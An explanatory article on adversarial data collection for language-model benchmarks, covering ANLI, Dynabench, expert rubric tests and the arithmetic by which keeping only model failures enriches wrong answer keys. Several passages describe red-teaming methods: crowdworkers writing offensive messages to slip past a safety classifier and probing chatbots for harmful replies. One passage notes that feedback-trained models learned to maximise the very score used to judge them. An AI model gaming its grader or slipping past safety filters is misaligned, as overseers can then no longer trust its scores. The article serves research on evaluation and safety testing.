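# Paying people to write text that AI models get wrong: adversarial data collection and its quality problems

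## How writers are asked to defeat a model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples for testing and training language models, the AI systems that read and produce text. A model answers the examples as people write them, and the writers earn more, or finish sooner, when it gets one wrong. Researchers began working this way in the late 2010s, first in competitions and then with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Research groups and AI companies now run versions of it with physicists, finance professionals and other specialists.

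Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A writer types "Nobody could accuse this film of being dull", labels the review positive, and sees that the model has classified it as negative. The model under attack is called the target model, and the writer's label is recorded as the answer key, which is used to score later models. The example is an apparent failure while only the writer has judged it, and becomes a verified failure when a second person, the checker, agrees with the writer's label. This check is important because a mistaken example can produce an apparent failure just as well as a hard one. In ordinary collection, the same person would write a positive review with no model on the screen and no reward for beating one.

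### Why researchers wanted harder examples

The method arose because models were reaching human scores sooner and sooner on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) estimated that machines took around 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, a set of photographs. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test from 2016, models passed the human score in two years, according to the slides for *Adversarial NLI*. They did so in less than a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks released in early 2018, and Meta AI (2020) noted that they soon did the same on its harder successor. GLUE's makers had thought it "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", as *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) noted after models had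 solved it.

The scores were also suspect because data that people write to order tends to contain annotation artefacts. These are patterns, left by the way the writing was done, that give away the answer without the intended reasoning. In an early set of questions about pictures, "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions that began with "how many", so a program could get that share right without looking at the picture. Writers who have to produce a false statement may use "not" or "never" more often than others do, and a model can learn that pattern.

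Asking people to write examples against a live model seemed like a way to reduce models' reliance on shortcuts and keep tests from becoming outdated. If a model relies on a shortcut, a person trying to fool it can find an example where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Adding that example to the training data should make the next model rely on the shortcut less. Nie and colleagues also hoped that a test would never become outdated if its makers could keep renewing it against the latest model.

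### Two forerunners

Language researchers took the idea of a contest between software "builders" and "breakers" from computer security. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, ran a version called Build It Break It, The Language Edition. Builder teams submitted systems, some of which judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Breaker teams studied the systems' answers on practice sentences and then wrote minimal pairs, each consisting of a sentence from the supplied data and an altered copy. For example, "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!", which is just as positive but contains "mad", a word that a crude system could mistake for anger. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. Breakers earned more credit for breaking an accurate system than a poor one, so that they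 could not score well by choosing easy targets.

Breakers in that contest had no model to test their sentences on, so they had to guess what would make one fail. They supplied the answer keys themselves, and crowdworkers provided extra labels that anyone could use to check for serious discrepancies.

In *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), an interface showed writers the model's top five guesses as they typed a question and highlighted the words that most influenced those guesses. They came from Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which a host reads out a paragraph of clues, hardest first, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers tried to keep the model wrong for as much of the question as possible. In one example, the answer is the composer Brahms. The writer's first clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model guesses Brahms at once because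 Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. After the writer replaces the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and adds a detail about a disputed theme, the model switches to Chopin. A later clue mentions "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", which leads the model back to Brahms, so the writer gives the title in the original German, and the model errs again.

That last change targets the program's vocabulary and hardly makes the question a harder test of musical knowledge. Any writer who can watch a model respond may be tempted to make similar changes. Wallace and colleagues had some protection against this. Their 115 writers were enthusiasts who knew what a proper question looked like, prizes went to questions read at live matches between people and computers, and writers could submit questions that didn't beat the model. They also tested the questions on people,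 reading 60 of the 1,213 new questions and 60 standard championship questions to experienced players. The new questions were not harder for the players, who got 89.7% of them right, compared with 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The players also buzzed in earlier on the new questions.

### Adversarial NLI, step by step

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) scaled the procedure up from 1,213 trivia questions to well over a hundred thousand examples written by crowdworkers. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a context and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels for how they relate. In Meta AI's example, the context "Socrates is a man, and men are mortal" entails "Socrates is mortal", contradicts "Socrates is immortal", and is neutral about "Socrates is a philosopher", which could be true or false.

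Each writer in Nie and colleagues' project was given a context and a target label. In the first round, the context was a passage of 250 to 600 characters from Wikipedia. The instructions described the labels in everyday terms, asking for a hypothesis that was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. The writer submitted a hypothesis to fit the label, then saw the probability the target model assigned to each of the three labels. If the model chose the wrong label, the writer finished by adding a sentence on why it might have been wrong. If the model was right, the writer tried again with the same passage and label, up to 5 tries in round 1 and 10 in later rounds.

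Each apparent model failure went to two checkers. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as a verified failure. If they disagreed with each other, a third checker broke the tie. Two checkers who agreed on a different label could overrule the writer, and the team discarded examples on which no agreement emerged. Meta AI's announcement described a bigger reward for fooling the model, but Nie and colleagues report that the bonus also depended on the checkers. A writer whose example confused both the model and the checkers earned only the standard rate. Pay rose as the rounds became harder.

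At the end of each round, the team trained a new model on the fresh data together with older data, and writers in the next round faced that model. Writers in round 1 faced a single BERT model, one of the leading systems of 2018. In rounds 2 and 3 they faced a set of RoBERTa models, a newer and stronger type, and the software picked one at random at each turn so that writers could not rely on one model's quirks. Round 3 also added passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

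In a published example from round 2, the passage defines a melee weapon as "any weapon used in direct hand-to-hand combat", in contrast with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer had to produce a hypothesis that contradicted the passage and wrote: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model chose entailment. The writer explained that such weapons are good for fighting hand to hand but not at range. Two of the three checkers agreed that the hypothesis contradicts the passage, so the example passed. The third called it neutral, which is reasonable because the passage separates two kinds of weapon but doesn't rule out that a melee weapon might also work at a distance, as a thrown spear does.

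Checkers could agree unanimously on an odd example. Another published example pairs a passage about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, with the hypothesis that "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The writer meant it as an entailment, and both checkers agreed. The ages were correct in 2019, but the films are older now, so a model that answers "entailment" today matches the answer key but is wrong about the films.

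| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Tries per verified failure, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Seconds per verified failure, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) |

In total the project produced 162,865 training examples, 3,200 development examples (for tuning a model before the real test) and 3,200 test examples. Nie and colleagues took the growing number of tries and amount of time as evidence that each round's model was harder to beat. The jump from round 1 to round 2 fits that reading, though the team had also doubled the limit on tries between those rounds, which by itself could raise the average. The evidence from round 3 is weaker, because writers needed no more tries than in round 2 and took less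 time. On round 3's Wikipedia passages alone, which make for the fairer comparison, the mean rose to 7.4 tries, but the mean time was slightly lower than in round 2, at 337 seconds.

ANLI applied a failure filter, a rule that keeps only the examples a model gets wrong, to its development and test sets but not to its training set. An example could enter the development or test set only if checkers had verified that the model got it wrong. The training set also included hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, which no checker saw, and examples on which checkers had overruled the writer. Because verified failures were under a tenth of everything collected, most of the training data consists of attempts that did not fool the model, and only the writer had vouched for their labels. The description of ANLI as a set of model-fooling examples therefore fits only the 6,400 development and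 test examples and a minority of the training examples.

### Dynabench and the two uses of the data

Dynabench turned the procedure into a public website. Kiela and colleagues launched it with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Visitors or paid workers could type an example, then see the model's probabilities and which words had influenced its answer. The four tasks held about 268,000 examples when the paper came out. About 170,000 were for natural language inference, nearly all from ANLI. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts because they judged the subject too complex for crowdworkers. A year later, *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) added a tool that let any research group set up its own task on the site from a short configuration file.

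An ordinary test estimates how often a model errs on typical text. Kiela and colleagues argued for the platform because they were more interested in the worst case, when someone is trying to fool the model. A system in critical use will meet such people. They put the cost of writing and checking an ANLI example at close to $1.00, compared with $0.50 for a validated example in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI, two ordinary collections for the same task. They expected the price to rise as models improved and more attempts to fool them failed, but were betting that the test would stay useful long enough to justify the extra cost.

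In the preface to the proceedings of *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), the organisers gave two reasons for collecting data this way: to find out how good current models are, and to produce training data aimed at their weaknesses. Sam Bowman of New York University, an invited speaker, accepted the training use but rejected much of the testing use. He argued that adversarial collection could help locate a model's failures but could not yield a fixed test for comparing future models, because the choice of target model can change how models rank. Test data also needs to be more accurate than training data. A few wrong answer keys among 160,000 training examples may do little harm, but the same number in a test of 1,000 can account for the whole difference in score between two models.

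### Live feedback, gates and later filtering

Later projects have differed in when and how much writers learn about how the model did. ANLI, Dynabench and the Quizbowl interface gave live feedback. A writer who sees the probability of the right label fall from 95% to 60% knows that the last change helped and can make more changes like it.

Writers learn less about the model when it is tested only on finished questions. The writer submits a question, one or more models attempt it, and it goes forward only if they fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions written mostly by academics, used this method. It logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached expert reviewers. In the remaining design, someone else filters the tasks after the writers have finished. For ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), professionals in finance, law, medicine and other fields submitted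 tasks from their work, and an internal panel kept those that gave current models serious difficulty. Writers cannot adapt to a model they never see, although the *Xpertbench* writers were told to aim for tasks that few models would pass. The panel can still select faulty tasks, because a wrong answer key can make a task look difficult.

These methods overlap in practice, especially when a writer can retry the gate without limit. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) asked 47 business experts for questions about European executive decisions, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. One model answered each question, another graded the answer against the checklist, and the question passed if the answer met no more than 60% of the points, averaged over five runs. The experts needed about 30 attempts on average, so the gate acted as a slow form of live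 feedback. They could rewrite the question, the checklist or both, so they could pass either by posing a harder problem or by changing what counted as a good answer to the same one.

Arnal and colleagues have some evidence that the checklists were reasonable. They had an expert write an answer to 33 of the 413 questions, and independent experts who graded these answers without knowing their origin passed 92.4% of them. But the experts who wrote the answers had also written the questions and the checklists. Answers from specialists who were new to the questions would have been a harder test.

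*WorldBench* (2026), a set of questions about images, combines live feedback with an entry requirement. The writer presses a button to run four leading models on a question, and at least one must answer wrongly. This bar is low, since a question that three of the four models can answer is still accepted. For *MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of long conversations, software wrote the drafts and annotators edited them. An example was kept only if at least three of six leading models failed it and two further layers of reviewers then approved it. The annotators also had guidance on "unfair failures", cases where a model fails to do something nobody could reasonably have asked of it.

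### From crowdworkers to professionals

Kiela and colleagues observed in 2021 that verified failures had become rare in ANLI's later rounds, and they predicted that linguists who could sense the limits of a model's competence would become essential. Experts did take over from crowdworkers on the most advanced models, but most are experts in subjects other than language. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. A feature on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a former journalist who joined several hundred people writing sample requests for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. Mercor, the company that recruited her, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform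 each week. Both articles cover the expert-data trade as a whole, and only part of that work involves trying to defeat a model.

For OpenAI's *FrontierScience* test, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 42 former medallists and coaches from the international science olympiads to write short-answer olympiad problems, and 45 working scientists to write research tasks meant to take at least three to five hours each. OpenAI's internal models attempted the drafts. An olympiad problem that a model solved was invalid until its writer changed it, and a research task on which a model scored well had to be heavily revised or dropped. At least one other expert then reviewed each olympiad problem, and at least two reviewed each research task. The team published 160 of more than 700 questions. Wang and colleagues expect the test to be biased against OpenAI's models relative to other companies' systems,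 because OpenAI's models did the screening.

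## Collection reports and the problem of deciding when a model has failed

Adversarial collection depends on judging whether the model was wrong. With fixed labels, software can compare the model's label with the writer's. The writer's label may itself be wrong, so ANLI sent apparent failures to checkers. When a model answers in a few words, someone also has to decide whether different wording amounts to a different answer. When it writes a whole reply or report, there may be no answer key, only people's opinions about whether the text was harmful or good enough. The projects' own reports describe who made these judgments, and a few also give figures for how often other people agreed.

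### Short answers and the 40% rule

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by selecting a run of words from a passage, and the writer marks the correct run. Requiring an exact match would make "New York" wrong if the writer had marked "New York City", so Dynabench used a looser measure, word-overlap F1. It counted answers scoring above 40% as correct and those scoring below as failures. A randomised experiment on question-answering data used the same rule.

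F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the key, and recall is the share of the key's words that appear in the model's answer. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which simplifies to twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers.

Suppose a question asks where a conference took place. The writer marks "city of Paris in France" as the answer, and the model answers "Paris". Precision is 1 because the model's only word is in the marked answer, and recall is 1/5 because the marked answer has five words. F1 is then 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33, so the correct answer is counted as a failure and the writer earns a bonus. If the writer had marked only "Paris", the model would have scored 1. Any one-word answer fails when the marked answer has five or more words, so a writer can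 influence the result by choosing how many words to mark.

The rule also accepts wrong answers that share enough words with the answer key. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe encountering this error in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. The three, who have postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, had entered a contest at the DADC workshop to write 100 questions against a strong question-answering model on Dynabench. One of their questions asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on, and another asked when a walkway was open to pedestrians only. The last two rows below give the answers.

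| Answer key | Model's answer | F1 | Verdict under the rule | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | New York | 0.80 | Correct | Yes |
| city of Paris in France | Paris | 0.33 | Failure | Yes |
| A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy | Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy | 0.73 | Correct | No |
| 5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during DST | 5:00 am to 3:30 pm | 0.53 | Correct | No |

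By the team's own count, the model failed on 55 of the 100 questions, but the platform credited only 45 of those failures. It counted the other 10 wrong answers as correct, mainly because of the F1 rule. It also credited two false failures, both because the team had mistakenly marked answers that didn't fit their questions. So nothing like the Paris case turned up. But three linguists judging their own questions are a small and unusually careful sample, and a crowdworker paid for each failure has less reason to mark a short key.

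Because the model tended to give short answers, the team also began asking for complete ones, as in a question about the "full location" of a television show's plot. The key was "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean", and the model answered "South Pacific Ocean". That answer scores 0.5, a pass, but it would have failed if the key had been four words longer. The word "full" at least makes clear that a short answer isn't enough. A writer who left it out and still marked a long key would be testing whether the model could match a length the question didn't specify.

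The work was slow, taking about 40 minutes of labour per credited failure over the whole contest. That would have been 32 minutes if the platform had credited the 10 failures it missed. ANLI's crowdworkers had averaged three to six minutes, though on a different task and against older models. A team member working alone needed about 26 minutes per credited failure, while pairs needed 46 minutes of combined labour and trios 74. Romero Diaz and colleagues suspected that disagreement slowed the group sessions. Each member had rated, from 0 to 3, how confident they were that each question would fool the model, and members' ratings correlated only weakly to moderately.

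Success also varied by topic. The platform counted the model as failing on all 4 science questions and 5 of the 7 about literature, but on only 6 of 16 about history and 8 of 23 about sport. The team thought they did better on familiar subjects and on passages that told a story, and worse on passages full of data and lists. The numbers are too small to test this. The team also skipped passages that looked unpromising without counting them, so the rates describe only the passages they attempted.

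They acknowledged that many of the questions that worked were unnatural. One begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and continues for another 17 words. They suggested that platforms score questions for naturalness and train a language model to replace or assist the F1 rule. Such a model could distinguish a film from its sequel, but its own mistakes would then affect the decision about whether the answering model had failed.

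### Harmful replies and the people who rate them

Judging whether a message is harmful is even less certain, because there is no passage to check the judgment against. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) asked crowdworkers for messages they considered offensive but a classifier would label safe. The instructions defined an offensive message as one unsuitable for a friendly chat with someone the writer had just met online. Writers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, and the points had no cash value. The project collected 3,000 single messages over three rounds, retraining the classifier after each round, and then 3,000 replies within short conversations. The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 1.6 in the third, and rose to 2.89 when writers could use a conversation as context.

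The classifier's output was a fixed label, so nobody had to interpret it, but the writer's label was less certain. Two independent crowdworkers reviewed each safe message that the team added to the data, while the writer alone decided whether a message was offensive. Dinan and colleagues found the single messages clearly offensive, but some of the replies in conversations are milder. In one published example, a speaker says that they love to read, and the other replies "reading the menu doesnt count". The classifier labeled this safe, so it counted as a success for the writer. Plenty of readers would call it teasing, and if they are right, the classifier made no mistake. A stricter classifier makes writers more tempted to submit borderline messages, which are easier to get past it than plainly offensive ones.

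Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, applied the approach to chatbots. Crowdworkers held 5,784 conversations in which they tried to get unsafe replies from a bot, tagging each reply during the conversation. When they tagged a reply as unsafe, they also guessed how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels. This design treats harm as a matter of degree, and asking crowdworkers to predict other people's reactions makes their own unusual tastes less important.

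The released labels, however, were only "safe" and "offensive". About 40% of the 78,874 messages were labelled offensive, and only a third of those, roughly 10,000, came from the bots. People wrote the rest to provoke the bots, so the number of offensive messages in this dataset mostly reflects the writers' behaviour.

Anthropic's early red-teaming dataset, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), was much larger. Red teaming means probing a system for harmful behaviour so that its makers can correct it. The team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who held 38,961 conversations with models of four types and three sizes. At each turn the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The team left "harmful" undefined because they considered it subjective. Workers reported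 success about 35% of the time.

To see whether other people would agree, the team had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the writer and the three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the scale to success or no success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the writer. The last increase suggests that writers rated their own attempts a little differently from the reviewers.

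If raters call 35% of conversations successful, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters would agree roughly 77% of the time and differ on nearly one conversation in four. Two people rating at random at that rate would agree 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.49 puts agreement 49% of the way from there to 100%. Ganguli and colleagues described the agreement as poor to fair and consistent with what Xu's team had found.

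The choice of judge affected one of the main findings. The writers' ratings showed no clear sign that larger models were harder or easier to break. The team also had a separate model score replies for harmlessness, and by those scores, models trained with human feedback became harder to break as their size increased. Both measures were flawed, because the writers' ratings were noisy and the feedback-trained models had learned to maximise the same score used to judge them. The scoring model had itself learned from writers' choices between pairs of replies.

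Some apparent failures were doubtful for other reasons. Some replies seemed to disclose people's addresses, but the model had made the addresses up. Others answered technical requests whose danger only a specialist could assess, and the team didn't know whether its crowdworkers had that expertise.

About 50 people also wrote some 80% of the conversations, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Workers on the main platform were paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, so working faster earned them more, and some reused a template with a word or two changed. Ganguli and colleagues found that their comparisons between models held up after they allowed for prolific writers and for differences in writers' skill. But a model trained on this data still learns mainly from what about 50 people thought to try.

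### Expert tasks and scoring rubrics

Projects that ask models for long professional answers now usually grade each answer in parts, using a rubric of criteria that it either meets or misses. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting that were meant to be difficult for the leading models of July 2025. Each task has 15 to 59 criteria and took a writer 10 to 20 hours. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* uses rubrics of similar length.

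Rubrics make grading much more consistent. When two further specialists regraded 1,127 of the *ProfBench* verdicts, kappa was 0.912, far above the 0.55 that Anthropic's reviewers reached. People agree more easily on whether a report contains a certain figure than on whether a conversation was harmful. But the kappa covers only whether answers met the criteria, and much of the judgement goes into choosing those criteria beforehand.

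A third project accepts a question only after a model has failed it several times. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 81 doctoral students wrote questions based on recent theoretical papers. For each question, they also supplied the answer, the reasoning and a list of the concepts needed to reach the answer. Most answers are short, and long ones come with a checklist. A model first had to fail the question in all three tries without the concepts. Given the concepts, it then had to be right at least once and wrong at least once in three more tries.

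| | *ProfBench* | *Xpertbench* | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the task | A professional | A professional | A doctoral student |
| Who writes the rubric or answer key | The same person | A language model drafts it; the same person or another expert develops it | The same person |
| Who reviews it | A reviewer, at each stage | At least one other expert; senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks | Another student, who also repeats the model tests |
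| Who grades the models' answers | The writer, for three models; a language model for the rest | A language model with an expert-graded example to follow | A language model |

Two of the projects also limited how many tasks each writer could submit, to five for *ProfBench* and three for *Xpertbench*, which prevents the concentration seen in Anthropic's data. Rejection rates are harder to establish. *ProfBench* reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, but this is a revision rate, since writers could fix a criterion and keep it. *Xpertbench* reports "over 1,000" submissions and 1,346 finished tasks, which isn't enough to calculate a rejection rate.

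Three failures in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that solves a question half the time will still fail it three times running in one trial out of eight. Writers could edit a question and retest it until it qualified. If the edits made no difference, such a question would have a 49% chance of producing three straight failures at least once in five rounds. The reviewer's repeat test is a useful safeguard because such a question, having passed by luck, has only a one-in-eight chance of passing again.

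Ying and colleagues later tested 14 models on the finished questions without the concepts or documents, and the models scored 55.9% on average. Several were newer than the models used for screening, which explains some of the difference, but even the lowest score was 49.3%. The three failures in screening had shown only that one model could not answer a question on one occasion. The requirement that the model succeed at least once with the concepts helps check the answer key. A model is unlikely to arrive at a wrong key by accident, so a success is some evidence that the key is right, although the writer chose the concepts that lead to it.

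### Demands that the prompt never made

A person who writes both the task and the rubric can make a model fail without making the task harder. In EuroExec, a question qualified if the model met no more than 60% of the points on its checklist. Suppose a checklist has six points that the question calls for, and the model covers five. It scores 83%, so the question doesn't qualify. If the writer then adds three points that the question never mentions, and the model misses all three, the same answer scores five out of nine, or 56%, and the question qualifies.

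This can happen without any intention to cheat. Experts may assume that any good answer must contain what they would have said themselves. *Xpertbench*'s procedure could encourage this, because the language model drafts the rubric partly from the writer's own reference answer and may turn its incidental details into criteria. One of the project's categories of criteria even covers useful information "beyond the core requirement". A client might value such extras, but a model that leaves them out has still done what the prompt asked.

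The published *ProfBench* examples include both clear and debatable criteria. In one chemistry task, the model must calculate the volume of a solution needed to bring a mixture to a pH of 7.0, and a clear criterion gives that volume with a margin of error. In a finance task, the model must write a memo on how an international facility raised money for vaccination, what risks it faces and whether others could copy it. One debatable criterion requires the memo to state that vaccines are among the world's most successful and cost-effective health investments. The point is relevant, because the memo must also give context and assess whether the facility met its health goals, but a model could answer every question in the prompt well without including it.

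*ProfBench* has some protection against unfair criteria. Reviewers approved the prompt and then the rubric before the writer graded any answers, and writers were not allowed to use language models at any stage. This gave writers little opportunity to shape the criteria around a model's weak points, whereas EuroExec's experts could revise a checklist after each attempt. Reviewers could also have missing requirements added to the prompt, so that models were not graded on unstated ones. In a physics task that Wang, Jung and colleagues describe, the reviewer asked the writer to state in the prompt which form the answer should take and whether it had to be fully simplified.

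The software that grades *ProfBench* answers can't provide the same protection, because it receives only the answer and one criterion at a time. The team left out the prompt because they thought each criterion should make sense alone and the extra text might confuse the grader. Without the prompt, the grader can't detect when a criterion requires something the task didn't.

The grader can't overrule a mistaken criterion either. One *ProfBench* criterion requires the answer to identify the formation of a compound called an ylide as an SN2 substitution, a reaction in which one chemical group displaces another. The answer under review said that a substitution produces a salt and that a strong base then removes a proton from the salt to form the ylide. The grader marked the criterion as unmet because the ylide forms in the second step. The human expert had marked it as met, and Wang, Jung and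 colleagues list the disagreement among the grader's errors. The grader's reading matches standard chemistry. The criterion is defensible only if "formation" loosely covers both steps, and a model that describes the chemistry correctly loses the point whenever the grader reads the criterion literally.

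## Why keeping only model failures also keeps wrong answers

A model that answers correctly will disagree with a wrong answer key, so a filter that keeps only model failures tends to keep items with wrong keys while discarding most of the sound ones. This raises the share of wrong keys even if every writer is honest and the filter makes no mistakes. The increase is called error enrichment, and its size can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

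### The arithmetic of a failure filter

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study of image tests, writes the relation as

θ = πc / f.

Here π is the share of collected items that have a wrong key, c is the share of those wrong-key items that survive the filter, and f is the share of all collected items that survive. The product πc is the share of collected items that have a wrong key and survive, and dividing it by f gives θ, the share of survivors that have a wrong key. Filtering makes wrong keys more common when c is larger than f, that is, when wrong-key items survive more often than items in general.

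Suppose writers produce 10,000 items, 500 of which have a wrong answer key, and the model makes the same mistake as the writer on 5% of those 500. Keeping only the items where the model disagrees with the key then removes 25 wrong-key items and leaves 475. The number of sound items kept depends on how often the model answers the other 9,500 correctly. The last column of the table shows what remains after checkers remove 80% of the wrong-key items and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones.

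| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items left | Wrong keys left | Wrong share | Wrong share after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,900 | 475 | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 17% |
| 99% | 95 | 475 | 83% | 51% |

A better target model raises the share of wrong keys among the items kept before checking. It answers more of the sound items correctly, so fewer of them are kept, but when an item's key is wrong, even a correct answer counts as a failure. With the 80% model, the checkers bring the share of wrong keys back to the 5% the writers started with. With the 99% model, the same checkers leave just over half the keys wrong. To reduce that share to 5%, they would have to catch 99% of the wrong keys instead of 80%.

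Letting writers retry doesn't change the wrong share if every attempt carries the same risk. Each attempt has a chance f of ending in an apparent failure and a chance πc of ending in one with a wrong key, so the ratio πc/f is the same on the tenth attempt as on the first. But a writer who has failed to fool the model nine times may submit something more doubtful on the tenth attempt, which would raise π.

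### Apparent and verified failures in ANLI

We can roughly test this on text with data from ANLI, which reported how often the model disagreed with the writer and how often checkers then sided with the writer. The first three rows of the table are percentages of all submitted examples.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent failures | 29.68 | 16.59 | 17.47 | 14.79 |
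| Verified failures | 18.33 | 8.07 | 8.60 | 6.92 |
| Unconfirmed failures (the difference) | 11.35 | 8.52 | 8.87 | 7.87 |
| Unconfirmed share of apparent failures | 38% | 51% | 51% | 53% |

Verified failures fell by 56% against round 2's stronger target model, but unconfirmed failures fell by only 25%. The unconfirmed share of the total therefore rose from 38% to about half, which is the pattern error enrichment would produce.

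However, an unconfirmed failure does not always mean the answer key was wrong. The checkers may have failed to agree, or been wrong themselves. If the only cause had been checkers wrongly rejecting the same proportion of failures in every round, the unconfirmed share would have stayed at 38% instead of rising. Checker error could explain the rise if checkers made more mistakes as the examples became trickier.

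A mixture of the two causes fits the figures well. One such mixture assumes that in every round, 6.3% of all submissions were faulty examples that the model "failed" and the checkers caught, and that the checkers also rejected 22% of the sound examples that the model failed. These two values were chosen to match rounds 1 and 2 exactly. They predict 8.7% unconfirmed failures for round 3 (the actual figure was 8.87%) and 8.2% for its Wikipedia passages (actually 7.87%). Under these assumptions, faulty examples grew from 21% of apparent failures in round 1 to 38% in round 2. Other mixtures would fit about as well, so the numbers are only an illustration.

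Harder passages are another possible cause. Nie and colleagues cautioned that comparing error rates between rounds assumes that the writers and the difficulty of the passages stay constant. But they drew the passages for rounds 1 and 2 from Wikipedia by the same method, and in round 3 the unconfirmed share was highest on the Wikipedia passages, so the new genres are not responsible. Writers were also allowed more tries from round 2 onwards, which is harder to rule out as a cause because the extra tries may have been more strained.

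The examples that passed the checkers seem to have been of good quality. A linguist reviewed 500 development examples from each round and flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. Agreement between writers and checkers on the development and test examples fell slightly, from a kappa of 0.72 in round 1 to 0.68 in round 3, but stayed close to the 0.70 for SNLI, a non-adversarial dataset. Checking appears to have removed most of the excess wrong answers, though from round 2 onwards it also discarded half of the apparent failures.

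### Measuring the effect on images

To measure enrichment directly, a researcher has to know which keys are wrong before applying the filter. Guo had this information for ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, because people had relabelled the set twice. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of the photographs according to ReImageNet, the newer relabelling, and for 15.7% according to ReaL, the older one. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the photographs.

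Guo used 103 publicly available image classifiers as filters. A single ResNet-50, a standard classifier from the 2010s, misses about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those have a wrong label. All 66 classifiers in the main group, which were trained on ImageNet's own labels, miss the same 1,892 photographs. ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of them have a wrong label (69% according to ReaL). Another 26% have a correct label but show several objects, so a classifier may have named a different one. Only 11% are correctly labelled photographs of a single object, which is what the builder of a hard test is looking for.

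We can put Guo's counts back into the formula. The single ResNet-50 keeps about 59% of the wrongly labelled photographs and 19% of the correctly labelled ones. The filter that requires all 66 classifiers to fail keeps only 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs and 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. A filter can therefore remove about four-fifths of the errors and still leave a set made up mostly of errors, because it removes an even larger share of the correctly labelled photographs.

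These counts also suggest that 95% was a high value for c in the worked example. Classifiers often reproduce ImageNet's wrong labels, probably because people labelled their training photographs in a similar way. If c were 59%, then 38% of the items surviving the model with 95% accuracy would have wrong keys, instead of 50%.

Each time a stricter filter halves the number of surviving photographs, the share of them with wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. The factor would be 2 if tightening the filter removed only correctly labelled photographs, and 1 if it removed correctly and wrongly labelled photographs at the same rate. Requiring more classifiers to fail gives a factor of 1.34, and requiring one classifier to fail on more crops of the same photograph gives 1.49.

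Single classifiers show the same pattern. Wrong labels account for 18% of the mistakes made by AlexNet, the least accurate of the 66, and 42% of those made by the most accurate. Guo points out that this is largely the same finding, since a classifier's error rate is the share of photographs kept when that classifier is used as the filter.

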